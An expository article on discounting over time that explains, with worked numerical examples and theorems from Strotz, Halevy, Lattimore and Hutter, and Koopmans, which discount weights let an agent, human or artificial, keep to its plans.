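# Evaluation Time and Event Time in Discounting: Which Agents Keep to Their Plans

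## The two dates behind a discounted value

Discounting means giving a benefit or a cost less weight the later it arrives. Someone who would rather have $100 today than $100 in a year is discounting, and so is a government that gives a flood in 2090 less weight than the same flood in 2030. Economists use discounting to model almost any choice whose consequences spread over time, from saving for retirement to building a dam. Two dates matter in discounting, although people often speak of "the discount rate" as if only the date of the benefit did. The evaluation time, τ (the Greek letter tau), is when the agent ranks its options. The event time, t, is when the thing it values happens. The gap between them, t − τ, is the delay.

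An agent that decides once and never reconsiders can ignore the evaluation time τ, because it stays fixed, but most agents do reconsider. If a person resolves in January to start saving in March, her evaluation time will be March when she has to start. Even if she has learned nothing unexpected since January, whether she still wants to save depends on how her discount weights vary with evaluation time and event time.

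Writing this down takes a measure of how good each event is. Utility is that measure: a number attached to an outcome, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. An agent at τ who faces a stream of events, one for each date, values the whole stream as

V(τ) = Σ D(τ,t) × u(x_t), summing over every event time t from τ onward.

Here x_t is what happens at t and u(x_t) is its utility. D(τ,t) is the discount weight, the factor by which an agent evaluating at τ multiplies the utility of an event at t. Since D takes two dates, the weights fill a table with one row for each evaluation time and one column for each event time. The same object appears in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) under the name "discount matrix". For weights of 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in days, the table begins like this:

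| Evaluation time | Event on Monday | Event on Tuesday | Event on Wednesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday | past | 1 | 1/2 |
| Wednesday | past | past | 1 |

Each row is a complete set of priorities for one day. Only the ratios within a row affect that day's choices, because doubling every number in the row doubles every option's value and leaves their ranking unchanged.

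### What a weight can depend on

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Strotz looks forward to a glass of champagne on September 26. If he cares about that date because it is his birthday, its weight stays the same as the day approaches. Such weights are fixed-date weights, which depend only on event time, apart from a common rescaling of each row. A contractor who gives full weight to everything before her contract ends on December 31, and none to anything after, also has fixed-date weights.

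Strotz might instead weigh the champagne by how far off it is. The weight on September 26 then changes, probably rising, as the date approaches. These sliding weights depend only on the delay, so the whole curve moves forward with the agent, as in the table above, where each row is the previous row moved one column to the right.

Sliding weights make it hard to say whether a person's preferences have changed. *Indexical utility* (Spohn 2024) distinguishes valuing $100 in a week from valuing $100 on 8 November. On 1 November these are the same payment. Suppose its present value to her is 10. On 2 November the 8 November payment is six days away and its value has risen to 11, while $100 in a week is still worth 10. She can truthfully say both that her attitude to waiting has not changed and that she values the 8 November payment more than she did the day before.

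Hunger is an everyday example of how a choice can depend on evaluation time. *Decision Behavior* (Davies, 2010), a set of lecture notes, describes an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery in a week. Among workers who would be hungry at delivery, 78% of those who were hungry when choosing picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just had lunch. Among workers who would be full at delivery, the figures were 42% and 26%. The delay was a week for everyone, so the difference within each pair comes from how hungry people were when they chose.

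Strictly, hunger changes the utility of a snack and not its discount weight. The example has to work that way because if D depended only on τ, it would multiply a whole row by one number and leave every ranking unchanged. Evaluation time makes a difference only when it changes how options compare, either by changing the utilities, which a later section covers, or by changing how fast the weights fall. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes the second case, in which a person discounts at one steady rate when she evaluates in one period and at a different steady rate when she evaluates in the next.

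A rule of thumb from an online discussion of discount rates sorts these cases by whether the agent will stick to its plans. It consists of three claims:

- Dependence on event time alone is always safe, whatever shape the weights have.
- Dependence on evaluation time alone might make the agent inconsistent. If it does, the agent is probably open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the agent worse off for certain.
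- Dependence on delay is safe if and only if the weights fall at a constant rate, meaning that each further day of delay shrinks the weight by the same factor.

The rule came as a suspicion, without proofs. The next section tests it.

### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example of what can go wrong when an agent discounts by delay. Their paper is about how an artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human-level abilities or better, might plan, but the arithmetic holds for any agent. The agent uses the weights in the table, 1/(1 + delay), which are the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. On Monday, it knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. For simplicity, let the utility of a sum equal the sum.

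On Monday, the 16 available on Tuesday is one day off and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8. The 30 available on Wednesday is two days off and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10. So on Monday the agent hopes it will wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is immediate and worth 16, while the 30 is one day off and worth 30 × 1/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

Waiting from Tuesday to Wednesday now reduces the weight by a larger fraction, though the agent has learned nothing new overnight and both sums are the same. Seen from Monday, the extra day cuts the weight from 1/2 to 1/3, leaving 67% of it, while seen from Tuesday it cuts the weight from 1 to 1/2, leaving 50%. Since 16 is about 53% of 30, the agent will wait only if the extra day leaves more than 53% of the weight, so it prefers to wait when it evaluates the choice on Monday but not on Tuesday.

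### Time consistency, time invariance and stationarity

Three conditions describe what this agent does and fails to do. The definitions follow *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015), which states them for single dated payments.

*Time consistency* means that the ranking of two dated options does not change merely because the evaluation time moves. When τ moves from Monday to Tuesday and the payments stay on Tuesday and Wednesday, the agent switches from the 30 to the 16, so it is not time consistent.

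*Time invariance* means that the ranking does not change if the evaluation time and all event times shift by the same amount. On Monday the agent values 16 on Tuesday at 8 and 30 on Wednesday at 10, so it prefers the 30. On Tuesday it assigns the same values to 16 on Wednesday and 30 on Thursday, so it still prefers the 30. The agent is time invariant, as is any agent with sliding weights and unchanging utilities. Halevy describes such an agent as using "stopwatch time", which restarts at each evaluation and does not depend on the calendar date.

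Preferences are *stationary* if, at one evaluation time, adding the same delay to both options does not change their ranking. On Monday, the agent values a payment of 16 that day at 16 and a payment of 30 on Tuesday at 15, so it prefers the 16. If both payments are delayed by a day, their values on Monday are 8 and 10, so the agent prefers the 30. Its preferences are therefore not stationary.

The failure of stationarity is easy to mistake for the failure of time consistency because the numbers 16 and 15 appear in both. In the first, they are the values the agent assigns on Monday to a hypothetical pair of payments, and in the second, they are the values it assigns on Tuesday to the real pair. The values match only because the agent is time invariant. Two other agents, facing the same sums, show how one condition can hold without the other.

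Suppose an agent writes down Monday's row and uses it for good. On Tuesday it still values the Tuesday payment at 8 and the Wednesday payment at 10, so it waits, as planned. Its preferences on Monday are still not stationary, because it prefers 16 today, which it values at 16, to 30 tomorrow, which it values at 15. The agent is not time invariant either, since on Tuesday it prefers 30 tomorrow to 16 today.

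Suppose an agent evaluating payments on Monday multiplies their value by 0.9 for each day of delay, but uses 0.5 when evaluating them from Tuesday onward. On Monday it prefers the 30 due on Wednesday, valued at 24.3, to the 16 due on Tuesday, valued at 14.4. On Tuesday it takes the 16, because the 30 is now valued at only 15. The agent breaks its plan even though its preferences are stationary on each day, meaning that adding an equal delay to both payments does not change how it ranks them that day.

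| Weights | Time consistency | Time invariance | Stationarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/(1 + delay), sliding | fails | holds | fails |
| Monday's row, kept for good | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.9 a day on Monday, 0.5 a day afterwards | fails | fails | holds |

No row can have exactly two conditions holding, because Halevy proves that any two of them imply the third. The example illustrates the proof. Suppose that an agent on Monday prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, and that it is time invariant with stationary preferences. By time invariance, on Tuesday it prefers 30 on Thursday to 16 on Wednesday. By stationarity, it can bring both payments forward a day without changing its ranking, so on Tuesday it also prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday. This matches its ranking on Monday, so the agent is time consistent. The proofs of the other two directions are similar.

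Stationarity is less natural than it may look. *Time consistency and stationarity*, by Schwarz, gives the counterexample of a person who likes wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows that she will have some in nine days. She wants wine today but not in ten days. This violates stationarity, yet she and her later self agree entirely about day ten. Schwarz traces the problem to the assumption that an event's value does not depend on what happens just before or after it. Halevy denies that he needs this assumption, but Schwarz thinks that he does. The sum V(τ) certainly has it built in, because u(x_t) depends only on what happens at t. This probably matters little for one-off payments of money, but it can matter for wine or holidays.

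Readers who go to the literature should check what each author means by "stationarity", because the word has at least four uses:

- Halevy's use, the one above, matches the definition that Schwarz attributes to Fishburn and Rubinstein.
- Koopmans, in 1960, applied the word to whole sequences: putting the same first item in front of two sequences must not change their ranking.
- Frederick and colleagues use "stationary" for a utility function that stays the same over time, and also for a discount function that is the same in every period. The latter is close to time invariance.
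- Davies defines stationarity as a ranking that survives a change in the time of choice, which is time consistency under another name.

The mix-up affects how people read evidence. Davies cites an experiment by Ainslie and Haendel as a violation of stationarity. It offered people a choice between $50 today and $100 in six months, and another between $50 in 12 months and $100 in 18 months. Most took the $50 from the near pair and the $100 from the far pair. People evaluated both pairs from the same day, so their choices are evidence against stationarity in Halevy's sense. They are evidence against Davies's own condition only if people are also time invariant, and nobody had to choose again a year later. Frederick and colleagues point out that researchers who study such reversals seem to take for granted that people would later switch.

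### From Samuelson's model to Strotz's question

Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937 in a five-page article, "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Earlier economists had explained impatience by many motives, including the uncertainty of life and the pain of self-denial, and Samuelson combined them into a single number, the discount rate ρ. In the notation used here, his weights are D(τ,t) = (1/(1 + ρ))^(t−τ), applied to one utility function that never changes. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he wanted a way to measure utility, not a theory of choice over time. He made the rate constant "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. He did notice the two dates in passing, observing that under his equations a person who always discounts from the present moment spends exactly as she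 would have planned to at the start. Economists still adopted the model quickly, and Koopmans strengthened its standing in 1960 by deriving it from a set of axioms. In 1955, Strotz had asked what happens without Samuelson's weights. If a person chooses the best plan today and is free to reconsider it later, will she abide by it, even when everything turns out as she expected? He answered that once the present date moves forward she generally will not, because her discounting depends on the delay. Strotz thought that economists had overlooked the difference between calendar date and delay because it has no consequences while the present date is fixed.

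## Which discount weights keep plans consistent

Strotz's answer covers weights that depend on delay. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) covers every possible table of weights, including tables whose rows differ in shape. Lattimore and Hutter study artificial agents that learn from rewards, but their argument applies to any agent that maximises a weighted sum.

Their main result, Theorem 13, is that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when its weights have the form

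D(τ,t) = α(τ) × g(t), for every event time t from τ onward.

Here α(τ) is a positive number for each evaluation time, and g(t) is a curve over event times that is the same for every evaluation time. The rows of the table therefore differ only in scale. These are the fixed-date weights of the previous section. By the theorem, they keep plans consistent in every environment, and no other weights do.

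An environment here is a rule that determines the reward for each action, given everything that has happened so far. The rule can involve chance. A plan is a complete policy, with an action for every history the agent might face. Someone who plans to walk to work if it is dry and take the bus if it rains does not break her plan by taking the bus when it rains. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proves a similar theorem for continuous time but leaves uncertainty out of the model, because a rational person who faces random shocks revises her spending in every period anyway.

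### Proving it in both directions

Fixed-date weights are enough to keep plans consistent. If D(τ,t) = α(τ) × g(t), then α(τ) appears in every term of the sum V(τ) and can be factored out. On Tuesday the agent ranks its remaining options by the same sum as on Monday, multiplied by a different positive number, so their order doesn't change. Monday's own reward has dropped out of the sum, but it was the same for every option still open. This argument holds whether g falls, rises or jumps around.

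The other direction needs an environment in which any other weights lead to a broken plan. Lattimore and Hutter use a very simple one, in which the agent chooses between a reward of r at time t1 and a reward of 1 at a later time t2. An agent evaluating at τ prefers to wait if D(τ,t2) is more than r × D(τ,t1), or in other words if r is less than the ratio

D(τ,t2) / D(τ,t1).

This ratio is the share of the weight at t1 that remains at t2. If two rows of the table are not multiples of each other, the ratio differs between them for at least one pair of dates. If r is halfway between the two ratios, the agent wants to wait at the evaluation time with the higher ratio but wants the earlier reward at the other, so it makes a plan that it will not carry out.

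With the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + delay), the ratio of Wednesday's weight to Tuesday's is 2/3 on Monday and 1/2 on Tuesday. The fraction 7/12 is halfway between these ratios, so a choice between 7 on Tuesday and 12 on Wednesday makes the agent change its plan. On Monday the payments are worth 3.5 and 4, and the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 7 and 6, and it takes the 7. The choice between 16 and 30 in the previous section also made the agent change its plan because 16/30 lies between 1/2 and 2/3. With 30 on offer on Wednesday, any Tuesday payment between 15 and 20 would have had the same effect.

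The proof has to handle two more cases. First, if a date has zero weight in one row and positive weight in the other, there may be no ratio to compare. Lattimore and Hutter then offer the agent a choice between nothing and a reward on that date. The agent strictly prefers the reward at one evaluation time and is indifferent at the other, so its best plans at the two times differ. Second, their rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, but r can exceed 1 if the weights rise with time. Dividing both rewards by r fixes this.

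The standard is demanding because the agent must keep its plans in every environment. The hyperbolic agent breaks its plan when the Tuesday payment is 16, but it keeps its plan to wait when the payment is 12 and its plan to take the money when the payment is 25. An agent whose weights fail the theorem's condition can therefore keep every plan it makes for years, as long as it never faces a pair of options that would make it change its plan.

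### Checking a table by multiplication

Only the ratios within a row matter, so one can scale each row to give the present a weight of 1. *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function* (2026) uses this scaling for weights that can be any smooth function of both dates. The weights are this general because an investor may not know when she will die, and allowing for that uncertainty changes the discount function.

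Under this scaling α(τ) must equal 1/g(τ), and fixed-date weights become D(τ,t) = g(t)/g(τ). For any three dates a, b and c in order, it follows that

D(a,c) = D(a,b) × D(b,c),

because g(b) cancels on the right-hand side. The reverse also holds. If the equation is true for all such dates, let g(t) be the weight on t in the very first row. Dividing gives D(b,c) = g(c)/g(b), which is a fixed-date weight. So the equation is an equivalent test, and often a quicker one. It resembles the rule that changing dollars into euros and euros into yen should give the same amount as changing dollars into yen directly. The hyperbolic table fails at once: the weight on Wednesday as seen from Monday is 1/3, while going by way of Tuesday gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

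The multiplication test covers slightly less than the theorem, because it requires the present to have a positive weight at every evaluation. If Strotz cared only about having champagne on his birthday, most of his rows would begin with a zero, which no rescaling can turn into a 1. His weights would still have the form α(τ) × g(t), and he would still keep to his plans.

Drouhin defines the discount rate as the speed at which value falls as the event moves later, and shows that plans are consistent exactly when this rate does not depend on the evaluation time. (His theorem also allows for changing utilities, which a later section covers.) *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function* defines the rate differently, as the speed at which a fixed event's weight rises as the evaluation time moves towards it. For sliding weights the two definitions give the same number. But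 for fixed-date weights with a changing rate, Drouhin's rate depends only on the event time, and the investment paper's rate depends only on the evaluation time. A consistent agent's discount rate can therefore vary with evaluation time under the investment paper's definition, but not under Drouhin's.

### Strotz's result as a special case

Lattimore and Hutter derive Strotz's result from theirs in a few lines. Let the weights slide, and call Monday's row w0, w1, w2, w3 and so on. Because the weights slide, Tuesday's row is Monday's row moved one column to the right, so Tuesday has weight w0, Wednesday w1 and Thursday w2. If the agent is also consistent, Theorem 13 requires Tuesday's row to be Monday's row multiplied by some number α, so the same three days have weights αw1, αw2 and αw3. Both descriptions have to be true, which gives

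w0 = αw1, w1 = αw2, w2 = αw3, and so on.

Each weight is therefore 1/α times the one before it. If γ = 1/α, the weight at a delay of n days is w0 × γⁿ. This is constant-rate discounting, with no discounting when γ = 1.

Constant-rate weights are consistent because they are equivalent to fixed-date weights. The weight γ^(t−τ), where t−τ is the delay, can be written as γ^(−τ) × γ^t. The first factor depends only on evaluation time and the second only on event time. No other sliding weights split in this way.

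Strotz modeled a consumer who chooses in continuous time how to spread spending over the future, with no discrete steps or games of chance. Lattimore and Hutter expect Theorem 13 to carry over to continuous time with little change, and Drouhin's theorem supports this, at least where there is no uncertainty.

According to Drouhin, economists long treated Samuelson's constant-rate model as the only additive-utility model that allowed consistent plans. This misreads the result, which applies only when the discount weights depend on the delay between evaluation and event. An agent whose weights depend on calendar dates instead can use any discount curve and still keep to its plans.

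### Why any two conditions imply the third

Drouhin thinks economists gradually came to confuse time consistency with stationarity partly because both lead to constant-rate discounting. Halevy's result on the three conditions helps to separate them. The previous section illustrated one direction with numbers, and the general proof is hardly longer.

Each condition guarantees that a certain move leaves the agent's ranking of two dated payments alone: shifting only the evaluation time (consistency), only the payments (stationarity) or everything together (invariance). Each of these moves is a combination of the other two:

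- Shift everything forward a day, then bring the payments back a day. Only the evaluation time has moved, so invariance and stationarity imply consistency.
- Shift the evaluation time forward a day, then the payments. Everything has moved together, so consistency and stationarity imply invariance.
- Shift everything forward a day, then bring the evaluation time back. Only the payments have moved, so invariance and consistency imply stationarity.

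Consistency means that the weights have the form α(τ) × g(t). Invariance means that they depend only on the delay between evaluation and event. Stationarity means that each row of weights falls at a constant rate, which may differ between rows. Any two of these conditions together leave only Samuelson's weights, which fall at the same constant rate in every row.

Drouhin points out that a consistent agent whose preferences are not stationary cannot be time invariant either, so its preferences must depend on the calendar date or its own age. Halevy argues that most of the literature has assumed time invariance without stating it. Under that assumption, any failure of stationarity is also a failure of consistency.

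### Common weights and their verdicts

With Theorem 13, we can test any set of weights for consistency just by checking whether its rows are multiples of one another.

| Weights | D(τ,t) | Consistent? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No discounting | 1 | Yes | Every row consists of ones. |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 before a set date m, 0 from m onward | Yes | The date m stays put as τ moves. |
| Any fixed-date curve | g(t), for example 1/t² | Yes | Every row is the same curve. |
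| Constant rate | γ^(t−τ) | Yes | It equals γ^(−τ) × γ^t. |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + k × delay) | No | The same extra day costs a larger share of the weight as it gets closer. |
| Constant horizon | 1 if the delay is less than H steps, 0 otherwise | No | Every step brings a new date into view, and its weight jumps from 0 to 1. |
| A factor that depends on τ alone | α(τ) | Yes | It multiplies every option by the same number. |

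The fixed-lifetime and constant-horizon agents look alike on the first day, since both give full weight to everything up to some limit and none to anything beyond it. The contractor in the previous section, who cares about nothing after December 31, has a fixed lifetime and keeps to her plans. If she always cared about the next three months instead, her limit would move a day later each day. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent of this kind that puts off collecting a reward forever.

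An agent with fixed-date weights can appear to grow far more patient without breaking any plans. One example is an agent with weights 1/t², where t counts days from a fixed starting point. Lattimore and Hutter call such weights power discounting. On day 1 the agent gives day 2 only a quarter of the weight of day 1, and on day 100 it gives day 101 about 98% of the weight of day 100. It keeps to its plans because it already gave days 100 and 101 the same relative weights on day 1. A hyperbolic agent with weights 1/(1 + delay) has a similar curve on day 1, but on day 100 it still gives the next day only half the weight of the present one. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, ran constant-rate, hyperbolic and power discounting on a simulated agent that knew its environment, and reproduced a number of the theoretical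 results.

People probably do not become patient in this orderly way. Lattimore and Hutter motivate their general table by observing that children plan a few months or at most a few years ahead, while adults also think about retirement. The theorem permits weights that change with age, but a person with such weights is consistent only if, as a child, she already ranks the events of her sixties as she will at forty. If she gives those events no weight as a child and some weight as an adult, the rows of the table for those ages do not match, and she is not consistent.

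The last row of the table bears on the previous section's rule of thumb, which comes from a comment under *The Math of When to Self-Improve*, a LessWrong post about how to divide one's time between working and learning to work better. The theorem confirms the comment's claims about event time and delay. The comment also claims that dependence on evaluation time alone might make an agent inconsistent, which is too cautious for weights, since a weight that depends on τ alone always cancels out. But a discount rate that depends on τ alone can make an agent inconsistent, because the agent applies the rate over the whole delay, so the resulting weights depend on both dates.

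### Two meanings of a changing discount rate

The comment was an attempt to settle an argument between two commenters. One had written that anyone whose discount rate is not constant is a money pump, and the other had replied that a rate that is a fixed function of time is safe. An example shows that both had a point, because "a changing discount rate" can describe two different kinds of agent.

Suppose an agent can choose between receiving 100 in 2030 and 106 in 2031, and its utility equals the amount it receives. It makes a plan in 2026 and can reconsider in 2030. Its discount rate changes from 10% a year to 2% a year.

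On one reading, the agent's discount rate changes between evaluations. In 2026 it discounts all future years at 10%, and in 2030 it discounts them at 2%. In 2026 the 100 due in 2030 is worth 100/1.1⁴ = 68.3 and the 106 due in 2031 is worth 106/1.1⁵ = 65.8, so the agent plans to take the 100. In 2030 the 100 is worth 100 and the 106 is worth 106/1.02 = 103.9, so the agent reverses its choice and waits for the 106, although the payments haven't changed.

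The other reading ties the rates to calendar years. The rate is 10% for years before 2030 and 2% from 2030 onward, regardless of when the agent calculates. In 2026 the 100 is still worth 68.3. But the last year of waiting for the 106 is discounted at only 2%, so the 106 is worth 106/(1.1⁴ × 1.02) = 71.0, and the agent plans to wait. In 2030 it compares 100 with 103.9 and waits, as planned.

At a 10% rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it turns 100 into more than 110, and at 2%, if it turns 100 into more than 102. The offer of 106 was chosen to fall halfway between these thresholds. An agent that discounts the wait at 10% when it decides in 2026 and at 2% when it decides in 2030 will therefore plan not to wait, then change its mind. The agent with calendar rates uses 2% for that wait both times, so it plans to wait and keeps to its plan.

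*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents whose discount factor depends on when they evaluate rewards. At each step, such an agent receives a new discount factor and applies it to all future rewards, so its objective changes. The paper therefore treats the agent's choices as a game between its present and future selves.

A written schedule of rates can also be ambiguous. "10% for the first four years and 2% after that" is a calendar schedule if the four years always start in 2026. If the agent restarts the four years at every evaluation, the weights move with the evaluation date, and plans are inconsistent because the rate isn't constant. That agent also reverses its plan, but in the opposite direction, as the third row of this table shows.

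| How the agent uses the two rates | Value in 2026: 100 in 2030 | Value in 2026: 106 in 2031 | Value in 2030: 100 in 2030 | Value in 2030: 106 in 2031 | Keeps its plan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% for all years in 2026, 2% for all years in 2030 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 100 | 103.9 | No |
| 10% for years before 2030, 2% for later years | 68.3 | 71.0 | 100 | 103.9 | Yes |
| 10% for the next four years, 2% after that | 68.3 | 71.0 | 100 | 96.4 | No |

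### Weights that are nearly consistent

Theorem 13's condition for consistency must hold exactly, so a computer that stores constant-rate weights with small rounding errors has, strictly speaking, an inconsistent table. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 15 limits how much harm this inconsistency can do.

The theorem concerns a naive agent, which on each date follows the plan that looks best by that day's row and wrongly expects to see it through. The agent's regret is the value of its original plan minus the value of what it ends up doing, with both values taken from the first row. The gap between two rows is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, over all dates from the later evaluation time onward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

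regret ≤ ε + gap(1,2) + gap(2,3) + … + gap(T−1,T).

gap(1,2) is the gap between the rows for dates 1 and 2, and so on. T is the first date from which the total remaining reward, weighted by the first row, is at most ε whatever the agent does. The theorem holds for any ε above zero, and for ε = 0 if such a T exists.

The proof replaces one row at a time. It starts with the difference in value between the original plan and the agent's actual conduct, measured under row 1. Measuring under row 2 changes this difference by at most gap(1,2), because no reward exceeds 1. Under row 2, the plan the agent adopts on date 2 is at least as good as the original, so substituting it cannot make the difference smaller. The proof then repeats these steps with row 3 and the plan from date 3, and so on. Once it reaches date T, the substituted plan matches the agent's actual conduct on every date before T, and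 the rewards on the remaining dates are worth at most ε in total under row 1.

The agent that chose between 16 and 30 provides a good test of the bound. Monday's row gives Tuesday and Wednesday weights of 1/2 and 1/3, so on Monday its original plan to wait for the 30 was worth 10 and the 16 it took was worth 8. Its regret is therefore 2. Tuesday's row gives the same days weights of 1 and 1/2, and multiplying that row by 1/2 turns them into 1/2 and 1/4. The gap is then 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and with a largest payment of 30 the bound is 30/12 = 2.5. If the Tuesday payment had been 15.01, the agent would still have taken it, and its regret would have been almost 2.5.

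Multiplying Tuesday's row by a half does not change what the agent does on Tuesday, but it greatly changes the bound. Without the halving, the gap would be 2/3 and the bound 20, which is twice what the original plan was worth. Even a constant-rate agent has gaps between its rows if each row starts at 1. Lattimore and Hutter write constant-rate weights as γ^t, which makes the rows identical and the gaps zero. It therefore helps to scale the rows to match as closely as possible before applying the theorem.

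Lattimore and Hutter apply the bound to an agent that has consistent weights but can only look N steps ahead, and so treats everything further off as worthless. Its horizon is constant, so it is inconsistent by Theorem 13. But each row differs from the next only in the one date that enters the horizon, and that date's weight is tiny if N is large. Suppose the weights shrink by 10% a step, starting from 1. With a 20-step horizon, the regret is at most about 1.1, out of a possible total of nearly 9. With a 50-step horizon, it is at most about 0.05, out of nearly 10. A long enough horizon therefore keeps the regret small when the weights shrink over time. The constant-horizon agent in the table above gives full weight to every date up to its limit, so a longer horizon does not reduce the weight of the date that enters.

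In general, the bound cannot be improved much. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that gives no weight to the reward of the current step and full weight to nearly all later rewards before a deadline. At each step it plans to start collecting at the next one, but then postpones again because the rewards for waiting are slightly better. Measured by the first row, it ends up with nothing, and its loss can be made arbitrarily close to the bound. *Time Consistent Discounting*, the earlier conference version, has a looser bound with an extra term for the gap between the first row and row T.

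### What the theorems take for granted

Both theorems assume that the agent adds up weighted rewards. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that such an agent cannot prefer a steady life to one of ups and downs if the weighted totals are equal. But the assumption is less strict than it sounds, because a reward may depend on what happened before. In one of their examples, a diner prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same meal twice in a row, so pizza is worth 1.0 to her, or 0.7 if she had it the evening before. Schwarz's occasional wine drinker fits the model in the same way, since her liking for variety can be represented in the rewards rather than the weights.

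Past meals can therefore affect the value of later ones, but past rewards are not themselves counted, because the sum V(τ) starts at τ. The theorem also places no condition on the weights of past dates. Leaving out past rewards is harmless for an agent that adds up its rewards, since the past is the same whatever it does next. But it matters for someone who wants her life to contain more good years than bad ones, because how much she wants another good year depends on how many she has already had.

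Weights whose sum is infinite, such as hyperbolic weights or no discounting, need a further technical condition. An undiscounted reward of 1 a day for ever has infinite value, and so does the same stream without its first thousand days, so the agent cannot choose between them. Lattimore and Hutter therefore consider such weights only in environments where the weighted value of the remaining rewards shrinks towards zero.

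Finally, the theorems assume that the utility of an event does not depend on when the agent evaluates it. The office workers who chose a snack while hungry would have violated this assumption even with consistent discount weights. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) raises the same difficulty for public institutions. Many of them commit to a fixed schedule of discount rates, even though their decision-makers change and have different tastes. Webb asks what principle could justify keeping the schedule fixed when tastes change.

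## The case for discounting delay at a constant rate

Fixed-date weights of any shape keep plans consistent, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer a constant rate. Defenders of the constant rate also require time invariance, meaning that no calendar date should be special. The weights must then slide with the evaluation time, so that they depend only on delay. Constant-rate weights are the only sliding weights that keep plans consistent, so anyone who accepts both requirements has to accept constant-rate discounting.

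An agent that treats some dates as special needs a reason to. An agent that breaks its plans can also lose money. Suppose that on Monday the hyperbolic agent from the first section holds a claim to 16, payable on Tuesday. It would rather have 30 on Wednesday, so it pays 1 to swap. On Tuesday it prefers the 16, so it pays another 0.50 to swap back. It now holds the claim it started with and is 1.50 poorer. An agent that foresees the second trade can refuse the first, but a constant-rate agent doesn't need this precaution because its preference between the two claims doesn't reverse as time passes.

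### Neutral about dates, neutral about the present

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, published as *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting*, gives the two demands a philosophical basis. Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls both held the doctrine of temporal neutrality, which says that the mere timing of a good or a harm is no reason to care about it more or less. But "timing" can mean either an event's order relative to other events or its relation to the present. "Nixon was president before Carter" uses the first sense and is true whenever anyone says it, while "Carter's presidency is in the future" uses the second and was once true but is now false.

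The paper therefore distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. An agent that is neutral about dates is time invariant, meaning its ranking stays the same when the agent and all the events move along the calendar together. An agent that is neutral about which moment is present is time consistent, meaning its ranking stays the same when only the present moves. Any two of Halevy's three conditions imply the third, so an agent that is neutral in both ways also has stationary preferences, and its weights fall at a constant rate.

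Stationarity has little appeal on its own, though textbooks often list it among the axioms of rational choice over time. Someone who violates it hasn't yet changed her mind about anything, and nobody can exploit her if she sticks to her preferences. The derivation gives her a reason to satisfy it, because she can violate it only by treating some dates as special or by changing her mind later. The paper calls this a better case for stationarity than earlier ones, but leaves open whether it is compelling.

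### What Koopmans's axioms establish

The best-known formal support for constant-rate discounting comes from Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. He considers an agent that ranks programs, which are endless lists of what it will consume in each period. Two of his axioms do most of the work. In the cleaner version given by Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, they are:

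- *Initial-tradeoff independence*: how the agent trades consumption in the first period against consumption in the second does not depend on what it will consume afterwards.
- *Stationarity*: if two programs start with the same item, removing that item and bringing everything else forward one period does not change their ranking.

The remaining axioms are more technical. They require, for example, that small changes in consumption do not cause jumps in the ranking, and that consumption in the first period can affect it. Koopmans also assumed that a best and a worst program exist, according to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*. Bleichrodt and colleagues replace this assumption with weaker ones that allow unbounded utility.

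The proof first uses the axioms to show that the value of a program is a sum, V1(x1) + V2(x2) + V3(x3) + …, with a separate function for each period. Now put the same item in front of two programs. Everything else moves back a period, so V2, V3 and V4 do the work that V1, V2 and V3 did before. By stationarity the ranking stays the same. Two sums of this kind that always give the same ranking can differ only in scale, apart from added constants. So V2 is V1 multiplied by some number ρ, V3 is V2 multiplied by the same ρ, and so on. Writing u for V1, the value of the program is

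u(x1) + ρu(x2) + ρ²u(x3) + …

which is constant-rate discounting. (Here ρ is the factor by which each further period multiplies the weight, not the discount rate.)

Koopmans mainly wanted to show that such axioms imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programs. A short argument from Bleichrodt and colleagues' proof shows why an agent that satisfies them cannot weigh all periods equally. Let R be the value of consuming the same item forever. After the first period the same endless program remains, one period later, so R = u + ρR. If ρ were 1, u would have to be 0 for every item, and the agent would not care what it consumed. A later paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes the result as a technical difficulty for planners who want to treat all generations alike. The difficulty comes from the endless future, because an agent can weigh every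 period equally over any finite number of periods.

Koopmans's axioms apply to one ranking, made at one time. The agent in the first section that used a factor of 0.9 a day on Monday and 0.5 from Tuesday onward can satisfy all the axioms every day, but it still breaks its plans. Consistency also requires time invariance, which means that the agent uses the same ranking again later, so that on Tuesday it ranks programs starting that day as it ranked, on Monday, programs starting on Monday.

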